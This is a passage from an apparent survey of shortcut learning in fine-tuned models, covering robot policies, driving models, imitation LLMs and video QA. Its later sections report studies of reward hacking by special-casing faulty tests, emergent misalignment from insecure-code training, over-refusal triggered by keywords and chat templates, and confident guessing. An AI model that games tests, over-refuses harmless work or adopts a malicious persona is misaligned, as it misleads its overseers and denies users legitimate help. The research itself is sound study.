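With ordinary training, eight times as many demonstrations raised success by 18 points but barely reduced use of the shortcut. With 500 demonstrations, PerturBot still selected the instructed object in 90% of trials, so it had not simply learned to ignore the wrist camera. Its scores rose to 0.62 for edits to the image and 0.57 for edits to the instruction.

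The type of change mattered more than the amount of data. Adding distractors to the wrist-camera images alone cut distractor failures from 68% to 36%. When Liu and colleagues placed distractors at random, sometimes in the gripper's path, failures fell only to 50% and overall success dropped slightly, because the recorded movement was wrong for some of the edited images. Detailed captions raised the score for instruction edits from 0.24 to 0.47, but paraphrases of the original instructions raised it only to 0.28.

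Chavan and colleagues pasted pictures of distractors into their training images. With the full mixture of distractors on the table, this raised success from 39.5% to 100% in the task with a fixed container and from 14.0% to 64.0% in the task where the container moved. A version that also received a picture of the right object or container and guidance on where to attend reached 94.5% and 88.5% on the same tasks. On a real arm, the ordinary policy failed all 40 trials with distractors, while the modified one succeeded in 25.

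The internal state of the policy trained only with pasted distractors changed least when distractors appeared, but that policy placed objects less reliably than the modified version. It also kept less information about the container's location. A policy that stops responding to irrelevant objects may therefore lose some of the information it needs.

Training on varied images does not always keep a policy from relying on the camera view. Kim and colleagues' remedy first trains a separate network to give a movement the same description whatever the camera view, background or lighting. The policy then learns to predict that description for the next few moments as well as to choose an action. Another version trained on equally varied images from other tasks, but its predictions did not separate the movement from the surroundings. Both versions then trained on the LIBERO recordings that tied each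 task to one view. After the camera views were swapped, the first version completed the right task at a rate of 0.58 and had a substitution score of 0.05. The second never completed the right task and had a substitution score of 0.65, so the earlier variety had not protected it from the correlation between task and view.

On LIBERO-Plus, the method averaged 69.1% over the four kinds of change, compared with 38.2% for a plain clone trained on the same varied images. On the original scenes it reached 81.6%, below OpenVLA-OFT's 95.3%. Kim and colleagues warn that too much invariance can remove useful information, since a background may be irrelevant in one task but matter in another.

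### Driving models that explain their decisions

Some developers of driving systems have tried a different remedy, having a vision-language model write out its reasoning before it chooses an action. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested *counterfactual reasoning*, which means asking whether an accident would have happened without a particular cause. They trained five openly available models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on driving videos with and without accidents. Each model had to describe the situation, reason about it and then choose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. A comparison version of each model left out the counterfactual step.

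The added reasoning did change the chosen actions. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correct decisions rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases that called for a stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in cases that called for keeping speed. In normal videos without an accident, the share of decisions to stop or slow down rose from 25% to 69%. Further training with reinforcement learning did not remove the difference.

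To test whether the models had become better at recognizing causes, Oh and Lee hid parts of the video from before the collision and counted how often the decision changed.

| Hidden part of the video | Decisions changed, without counterfactual reasoning | Decisions changed, with counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Object that caused the accident | 46% | 52% |
| Irrelevant object | 46% | 55% |
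| Patch of background | 46% | 52% |

These figures are also for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and most of the other models were similarly unselective. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared. Since hiding some background affected the model as much as hiding the cause, many of its changed decisions may reflect inconsistency or a reaction to the edit itself. Maps of which image regions influenced the models' words also showed no clear shift toward the causes of accidents.

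Oh and Lee conclude that the written reasoning acts as a linguistic shortcut toward caution. When they added text to normal driving videos, the model with counterfactual reasoning stopped or slowed down in 72% of cases after text about hazards and in 79% after neutral text, so frightening words alone do not explain the caution.

Models showed the same caution when predicting a car's path in ordinary traffic. When the recorded driver moved at least half a meter to the side, a model trained without counterfactual reasoning predicted such a movement 18.9% of the time, compared with only 5.6% for one trained with it. Most of the recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model that rarely predicts a turn can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee suggest that this may explain some of the improvements that earlier work credited to better reasoning.

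## Formatting, length and tone in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on good answers can go wrong in two ways. The model may react to the wrong part of the prompt, for example by refusing a harmless question about computer security because it contains the word "exploit". Or it may reproduce the layout, length and confident tone of a good answer without the knowledge or reasoning that made the answer good.

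A model that refuses because a prompt contains a certain word shows causal confusion in the strict sense. The word is part of the observation and often appears alongside refusals in the training examples, but the people who wrote those refusals were reacting to harmful requests. But a model that copies the surface of an answer may have read its prompt correctly. If someone asks how two methods differ, a list of differences is a sensible reply. The model fails only because it can't fill the list with true statements, so hiding part of the prompt would not help.

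The cloning objective favors surface features because they make up most of the tokens. In an invented example, an answer has 100 tokens, and only one of them, a year, depends on a fact. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on each of the other 99 tokens from 1.5 to 1, the total loss falls by 49.5. If the model initially gives 50 possible years equal probability, learning the right one lowers the loss by only 3.9. A model can therefore reach a low held-out loss while getting few of the facts right.

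### How imitation models won over their raters

By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

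However, the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and more imitation data did not help. Fine-tuning had mainly changed their style.

| | Before fine-tuning | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
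| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows roughly how close a match to expect. One example prompt asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that raters without expertise or much time miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

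On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. The test counts exact matches with a reference answer, so a conversational reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact, and the drop does not prove that the model lost knowledge. The researchers attribute the drop to a tension between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. When they fine-tuned instead on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test, the score rose to 27. Practice at giving short answers may explain part of that gain.

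### What reasoning demonstrations teach

Researchers later trained models to imitate a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers. The training examples are long *chains of thought*, in which a model works through a problem step by step, often with false starts and checks, before answering. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on 17,000 such examples. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

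To find out which features of the examples mattered, they took a smaller set of 4,618 correct solutions, altered it in different ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each version. Over four mathematics tests, the original model averaged 54.2% and a model trained on the unaltered solutions averaged 66.3%. (The paper gives 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

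Wrong content did surprisingly little harm. Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer gave 63.1%, and replacing 70% of the digits with random ones gave 62.0%. Removing words such as "wait" and "but", which mark a change of mind, gave 63.0%. Changes to the order and coherence of the steps did more damage:

| Change to the reasoning steps | A third of the steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
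| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other solutions | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

A model can learn the length and vocabulary of careful reasoning without gaining its benefits. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These responses were also longer than those of the model trained on the intact solutions. The model trained with two thirds of the steps deleted used these phrases 45 times as often as the original model but was no more accurate.

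Small differences between these scores mean little, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and removing a fifth of the "wait"-type words lowered the average more than removing all of them. Content does matter, since the average fell to 2.7% when every digit was random. The examples with wrong answers may still have shown good reasoning, because a solution to a hard problem can contain many correct steps before it reaches a wrong answer.

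Other experiments found that even badly broken reasoning can help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on a formal solver's step-by-step records. Models trained on records unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct records, and did better on unfamiliar types of problem. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such intermediate text as thinking, reports that fine-tuning on incorrect steps with correct final answers beat fine-tuning on correct steps. It also describes Dualformer, which became more accurate when trained on search records with steps removed at random, whereas deleting steps hurt Li and colleagues' model. The studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear why broken steps help in some cases and harm in others. But they show that a model can give correct answers without having learned to write valid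 steps.

The mannerisms may sometimes accompany a real change in how a model works. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning with one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model trained on the stronger model's reasoning often wrote "wait" and "maybe", which the other almost never did, and the paper suggests it may therefore explore more alternatives. Word counts can't confirm this, because some models write "wait" to no purpose. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of models trained on a stronger model's outputs. It found patterns associated with self-reflection and with checking calculations, including some that researchers could use to make a model overthink or reason more directly. This suggests that training had changed more than the models' vocabulary.

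### Templates and keywords that trigger refusals

Safety training can teach a model to respond to the wrong cue in a prompt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, identify two spurious correlates in the examples developers use to teach models to refuse harmful requests. One is the chat template, the fixed markup that software puts around a user's message. The other is sensitive vocabulary, such as "vulnerability", which also appears in harmless requests.

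For each correlate, they designed an addition to ordinary fine-tuning. To find the words that trigger refusals, they masked each word of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of the recorded refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests that contained the most influential words, and the researchers added these requests to the training data with helpful answers. To reduce reliance on the template, they computed the loss twice for each example, once normally and once with the template hidden from the model, and minimized

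L(y | x) + α · L(y | x without the template)

where x is the full prompt, y is the recorded answer and α sets the weight of the second term. Hiding the template is an intervention on a nuisance variable, much like masking the dashboard.

These results are for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Safe responses to harmful requests | Drop without the template, in points | Refusals of harmless requests | Mathematics problems solved |
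|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2% | 12.8 | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| With added harmless requests | 85.9% | 14.4 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| With the template hidden half the time | 91.1% | 4.8 | 48.0% | 89.6% |
| With both | 86.1% | 3.6 | 33.7% | 91.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse nearly half of the harmless requests in test sets designed to reveal excessive caution. It still solved about as many mathematics problems, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Each addition reduced the problem it targeted and barely affected the other, which suggests that the template and the vocabulary are separate shortcuts. Adding harmless requests also made the model respond safely to fewer harmful ones.

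The drop without the template is less conclusive, because a prompt without its usual markup is also unfamiliar to the model. Another model, Qwen3-4B, lost 13.8 points without the template before this safety training and 15.8 points after ordinary fine-tuning, so most of its dependence on the template existed before the training.

A misleading cue in the prompt can also affect a model without any fine-tuning. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a worked example in the prompt shares much of its wording with the new problem, models often copy the example's intermediate steps and even its conclusion.

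### Answering questions about a video without seeing it

The text of a question can become a shortcut when a model is supposed to use other evidence. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both video and text, on 57,000 multiple-choice questions about short clips. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question three times without the video and removed those it got right every time. They then tested the fine-tuned model on held-out questions from the same dataset and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and differently worded questions.

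| Test | Training | Accuracy with video | Accuracy from text alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 19.3% | 29.8 |
| Same dataset | after fine-tuning | 89.6% | 49.8% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | before fine-tuning | 61.1% | 21.3% | 39.8 |
| Perception Test | after fine-tuning | 61.1% | 38.3% | 22.8 |

Fine-tuning taught the model patterns in the text that the original model had not used. On the familiar questions, accuracy with video would not reveal this, because it rose by 40 points, and the video contributed more than before. On Perception Test, the video contributed much less and accuracy did not improve. On five other benchmarks, accuracy from text alone rose on all five, while accuracy with video rose on four and fell on MVBench, from 58.0% to 56.5%.

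The shortcut appeared in all seven models the researchers tested. It was already substantial with 1,000 training questions and grew with more data. Shuffling the order of the answer options made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the wording of the options reveals part of the answer, but they could not identify the pattern responsible.

Their remedy does not require knowing it. They record the directions in the network's internal activity that text alone uses, and collect them as the columns of a matrix U. After every training step, they replace the accumulated change to a layer's weights, ΔW, with

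ΔW(I − UUᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the change that would alter the layer's response along those directions. Accuracy with video on the familiar questions was almost as high, at 89.2%, but accuracy from text alone rose by only 6.0 points instead of 30.5. On Perception Test, accuracy with video reached 64.3%. The method has a cost in principle, because it also blocks useful new ways of reading the text along those directions.

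### Does cloning teach guessing?

Gudibande and colleagues describe a further danger in imitating a stronger model, crediting the argument to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg. Suppose a training answer includes a fact that its writer knows but the model doesn't, and the prompt doesn't contain it. Training still raises the probability that the model will state the fact. Across many such examples, the model can learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a new question, and to state the guess specifically and confidently.

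Suppose, with invented figures, that a writer answers 95 of 100 questions and writes "I don't know" to the other 5. The model knows the answers to 60 of the 95, and it cannot tell which of the remaining 40 questions the writer could not answer. To predict the writer as well as possible, which is the cloning objective, the model should give "I don't know" a probability of 5 in 40, or 12.5%, on each of those 40. On 40 new questions of this kind, it will admit ignorance about 5 times and guess about 35 times, whereas an honest model would admit ignorance all 40 times. Conversely, a model that knows more than the writer can learn to write "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

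The writer's knowledge is a hidden cause of the answer, like the tail light that the drone did not record. More examples from the same writer would teach the model the facts they contain, but not when to answer "I don't know".

The imitation models fit this argument, since their tone became almost uniformly authoritative while their factual accuracy stayed the same or fell. But they might have adopted the tone even if every training answer had contained only facts they already knew. Training on ChatGPT's answers to short factual questions raised the model's score from 20 to 27, even though those answers probably included facts it did not know. This seems to count against the argument but does not refute it, because the test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only help a model's score. Gudibande and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would fine-tune one copy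 of a model on facts it already knows and another on facts it does not, then count wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

Cloning can teach a model to decline to answer when the prompt contains the reason to decline. The imitation models became less toxic with more training, as they learned to decline the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declines. But the prompt doesn't show whether the model knows a fact. Fine-tuning can teach a model to admit ignorance only if the training answer is "I don't know" for questions the model itself can't answer, and only if its internal activity reflects that it lacks the answer.

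The argument is weaker for problems that a model can work out for itself. In the method of Phan and colleagues, a model that fails to solve a problem is shown part of a reference solution and tries again. If the new attempt scores higher than all its unaided ones, training makes that attempt more likely given the original problem without the hint. According to the argument, training on an attempt written with information the model will lack should cause trouble, yet Phan and colleagues report consistent gains over reinforcement learning alone. Unlike a question about a date, though, a mathematics problem contains what is needed to solve it. The method also selects the attempts by score and combines them with reinforcement learning, so the gains are weak evidence about cloning by itself.

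Phan and colleagues warn that models trained directly on reference solutions can end up memorizing them or imitating them superficially. A comparison by Li and colleagues fits this warning. When they fine-tuned a model on short solutions from a public dataset instead of long chains of thought, its average score on the four mathematics tests fell to 43.8%, about 10 points below the original model's. A short solution leaves out the work its writer did to find it, so a model that imitates it may have to guess the next step. However, the short and long solutions came from different sources, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

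### When style is part of the request

Much of what looks like surface copying is what the developer wanted. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models followed instructions far better than the original models, and the researchers counted the less toxic style as a benefit. Someone who asks for a summary wants text in the form of a summary, so a model that learns that form from examples has learned part of its task.

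Training examples alone cannot always show which pattern a model should learn. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a case where they cannot. Each of 200 training examples gives two numbers and an answer, such as 3 and 7 with the answer 5. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example, and neither is wrong unless someone has specified which number to use. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model followed the first rule in 65.3% of test cases and the second in 34.7%.

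Adding a sentence to each training prompt that said which number mattered did not reliably help once the sentence was gone. With this method, the model used the intended number in 36.8% to 56.3% of cases, depending on which number it was and how the sentence described it. Gao and colleagues had more success with the objective

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when the prompt also states the right rule, and L₋ is the loss when it states the wrong one. Minimizing this makes the recorded answer more likely after the right statement and less likely after the wrong one. The model then followed the intended rule in 96.3% to 100% of cases, without any such statement in the test prompt. The method works only if someone can name the unwanted rule in advance.

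A regularity can also be useful in one setting and harmful in another. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues added early diagnostic suggestions, 70% of them correct, to some invented patient histories. A model that gives these suggestions some weight has learned something true about the training data. The fine-tuned model chose the right diagnosis in 65.8% of test cases without a suggestion, but in only 37.0% of those with a misleading one. Whether it relied on suggestions too much depends on how accurate they will be where the model is used.

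Shin and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether a learned regularity is a problem: what it depends on, and whether the evidence still affects the answer. A habit of using lists for comparisons is usually not a problem, because lists suit most readers and don't determine the content. Using a chat template as a trigger for refusals may be harmless as long as every request arrives inside one, but it no longer protects anyone once a user can remove the template. A confident tone is a problem if the model uses it for correct and incorrect answers alike, because it then doesn't help a reader judge whether to believe the answer.

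## Flawless examples that teach the wrong lesson

In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner trained a model only on answers that involved no cheating, and it cheated more often afterward. This is an exception to the expectation that a model that imitates only correct and honest answers will be correct and honest itself, at least on tasks like the ones it trained on. Even if a developer had enough expert reviewers to remove every confident wrong answer from the training data, the model might still learn to cheat.

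### Honest programs written under a prompt to cheat

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Each task asked for a short program and listed some tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct program fails such a test. The model can pass it only by *special-casing*, which means writing the program to return the expected output for that particular input. The researchers counted this as a hack.

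They prepared the training data and the models as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote some reasoning and a program for each task. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers drew ten answers per task, selected ones that were not hacks, used a language model as a judge to discard any hacks that remained, and checked the result by hand. This left 146 answers.
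3. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the system prompt and another copy without it.

On new tasks from the same source, the copy trained with the prompt hacked less than the original model, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more. Hacks left in the training data are an unlikely explanation. Filters sometimes miss hacks, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples that passed a test-based filter were hacks. But here the manual check had removed the two or three hacks the judge missed, and the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge.

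The programs were genuine attempts at the task, but the model mentioned a test in half of the reasoning texts that preceded them. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that one of them was wrong. In one answer, the model decided to return the first of three numbers because a faulty test seemed to require it, then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. A filter that checks only programs accepts this answer.

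The researchers conclude that training on such reasoning makes a model more likely to reason about hacking. This can raise the hack rate even though no training answer is a hack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of the model's answers normally include reasoning about getting around the tests, and half of those are hacks, for a hack rate of 5%. Under the system prompt, 60% of answers include this reasoning and 30% are hacks. Discarding the hacks leaves 70 of every 100 answers, and 30 of those 70, or 43%, still include the reasoning, compared with 10% normally.

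A perfect imitator of these 70 answers would never hack. But if training raises the share of answers with suspicious reasoning to 43% and only halves the chance that such reasoning leads to a hack, from 50% to 25%, the model will hack in about 11% of its answers, twice as often as before. A model that started with suspicious reasoning in 80% of its answers and hacks in 40% would also end up at 11%, but that would be an improvement.

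Results on other models are consistent with this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. But every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also report that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on answers that were all hacks. Critics object that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the prompt, and a model that sees hacks only after an instruction to hack may just learn to follow the instruction. When the researchers removed the prompt in both cases, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest answers.

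A more important gap is that nobody trained a copy of the model on the programs alone, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the reasoning. It also covers only one kind of coding task. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

### Traits that no reader can find in the data

The programs might also carry some trace of the prompt. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a typical procedure. A model with the system prompt "You love cats" continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to cats. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the prompt, and ask it 50 questions,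 such as what its favorite animal is. If the copy names cats more often than before, it has learned the preference from the numbers.

The effect is real but not universal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute and lets the weights change only along a few directions. The inherited trait may also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found that the trained model often became more likely to name the original color or a related one, so a test for a single trait could miss the change.

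Subliminal learning is most consistent when both models derive from the same original. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner saw their effect in other models too, and took this as evidence that it was not purely subliminal. That evidence is now weaker, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Still, reasoning that openly discusses how to pass a faulty test can influence a model without a hidden channel.

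The expert in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, which had been instructed to cheat, but the policy never saw that instruction. Training made the policy more likely to give the expert's answers when prompted with the task alone. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case where removing explanatory context increased reward hacking.

### The same code in reply to a different request

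A model can learn different things from the same answer, depending on the request that comes with it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the recorded answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

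*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from that work. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but in each example the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

Harmless answers can also cause the problem. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. A reviewer checking the unusual answers for harm would have had no reason to reject any of them.

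*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains such results with a causal graph. The dataset curator's intent determines both the task in the examples and the *persona*, the character or manner the examples share. In the insecure-code data, the task is to write code with vulnerabilities and the persona is someone who hides them on purpose. The curator's intent is therefore a confounder of task and persona. Because the two occur together in every example, fine-tuning cannot separate them.

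To explain why the persona then appears elsewhere, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the model's probability of answer y to prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

where the sum runs over the personas p that the model can adopt. Before fine-tuning, the prompt largely determines the persona, so a child's question might bring out a teacher. Fine-tuning on examples that all share one persona raises that persona's probability P(p | x) for every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the data.

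They cite the educational version as evidence, saying that its curator chose an educator's persona instead of a malicious one. But Dubiński and colleagues report that the two datasets contain the same answers. If so, the answers alone cannot determine the persona. It must depend on what an answer suggests about its author, given the request.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to a malicious persona and 99% to an honest one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious persona writes insecure code 90% of the time, and the honest one does so by mistake 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of the malicious persona to 15%, and a second raises it to 77%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both personas would usually supply it, so the probability would stay near 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally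 apply Bayes' rule, but it also adjusts the model to make the recorded answers more probable, which should favor the persona more likely to write them.

Later results make the contrast between the two datasets less clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 6.25% for a single model trained on the educational version, and 1.75% to 5.25% for models trained on the original. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, so these results don't establish whether the two datasets lead to different rates of misalignment.

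Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the same questions were framed as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, although the framing gave no reason for a harmful answer. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the framing raised the rate only to 0.3%.

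This is closer to causal confusion in the strict sense than a shared persona is, because the classroom request is part of the observation. The request appeared with insecure code in training and later triggered behavior that it did not justify.

### Blocking the persona without naming it

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP (Gradient Projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), a remedy that does not require identifying the spurious correlate beforehand. It assumes that the persona changes the model's weights in a recognizable way.

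For a given weight matrix, training on an example pushes the weights in some direction, the *gradient*. GRASP treats this push as the sum of one part from the persona and one from the task, and makes three further assumptions:

- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its push is spread fairly evenly over many directions. Insecure code, for example, includes database attacks, weak encryption and passwords written into the program.
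- The persona's push is much stronger than the task's, because the original model did not expect this persona to accompany this task.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the total change in a weight matrix, ΔW, into components of the form uvᵀ, ordered by size. Each component responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output. Under the three assumptions, the largest component approximately matches the persona's direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least

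1 − 2m / (s√r) − a term that shrinks as 1/√N

where m is the size of the average task push, s is the average strength of the persona's push, r is the number of directions over which the task is spread, and N is the number of examples. If the persona's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9 once N is large. If the persona is weak, the bound can fall below zero and then guarantees nothing.

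GRASP uses this result in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, compute u and v for the largest component of the change. Keep these and discard everything else the model has learned.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune on the same data. At every step, replace the gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

In a two-by-two example with u = v = (1, 0), the blocked component is the top left entry, so the projection changes a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 1) into one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 1). Shin and colleagues used a similar projection against shortcuts in the text of video questions, but here the direction comes from a first round of fine-tuning.

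The third stage prevents new learning along the persona's direction without erasing what the original model already had there. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it important to keep what was already there because the task may need it. For instance, a security specialist has to understand how an attacker thinks.

GRASP was tested on insecure code, subtly wrong medical advice, and financial advice from Reddit. The Reddit documents were selected to be 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. The trained model was then scored on how often it took a right-leaning position on subjects such as healthcare and immigration.

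| Training data and measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers, all | not reported | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | not reported | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: new programs with vulnerabilities (the task) | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice: misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | not reported | 2.7% | 0.5% |
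| Medical advice: match with the intended bad advice, 0 to 5 | not reported | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Financial advice: probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Financial advice: quality of content, 0 to 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

On insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score. On the medical data, it reduced misalignment about fivefold with no loss on the task. On the Reddit data, it cut political drift by more than half, from 0.137 to 0.061.

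The insecure-code experiment also supports the claim that the largest component represents the persona rather than the task, since blocking it did not destroy task performance. Misalignment stayed at zero through three passes over the data with GRASP, but returned to 3.3% after the second pass with a version that found the direction from answers labeled as aligned or misaligned.

Some of the numbers are less impressive than they look. Most of the 59.1% goes away when incoherent answers are excluded, so the ordinary model was often incoherent as well as misaligned. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The model gave better financial advice after GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning, but much worse advice than before any fine-tuning, so the Reddit data did not teach it to give good advice.

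A larger limitation is GRASP's assumption that whatever is spurious is also surprising. An intended lesson can be both consistent and surprising. If a company trained a model to answer every question in a house style, GRASP might well remove the style. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that someone may have to inspect the largest component and decide whether to remove it. They also tested for misalignment only with general questions. They did not use prompts that resemble the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in models that had seemed safe.

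### Putting the explanation back into the prompt

*Inoculation prompting* deals with the persona by changing the training prompts. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune on otherwise unchanged examples, and leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with math answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different system prompts and tested each with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers.

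| System prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model trained with the neutral prompt learned both habits. Each of the other models mostly learned only the habit it had not been prompted to show, although no training answer showed that habit alone. This separation depends on the wording of the test prompt, since English in capitals fell from 75% to 35% when the neutral prompt did not include a request for concise answers.

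The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. When the training prompt read "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code or on unusual tastes became much less misaligned under ordinary prompts. A prompt worded like an effective one but without any mention of the code's flaws did not help. Tan and colleagues suggest that an accurate instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. They think the educational requests in Betley and colleagues' data worked the same way.

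Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had done the reverse by removing the instruction to cheat from the prompt before training. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they adapted the idea as a remedy for use in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues report that adding such instructions during training can reduce *specification gaming*, the exploitation of flaws in how developers specified the task.

Inoculation often fails to remove the trait completely. Earlier work had found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly also protect better against it. But according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to bring out misalignment often fail to do so, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests.

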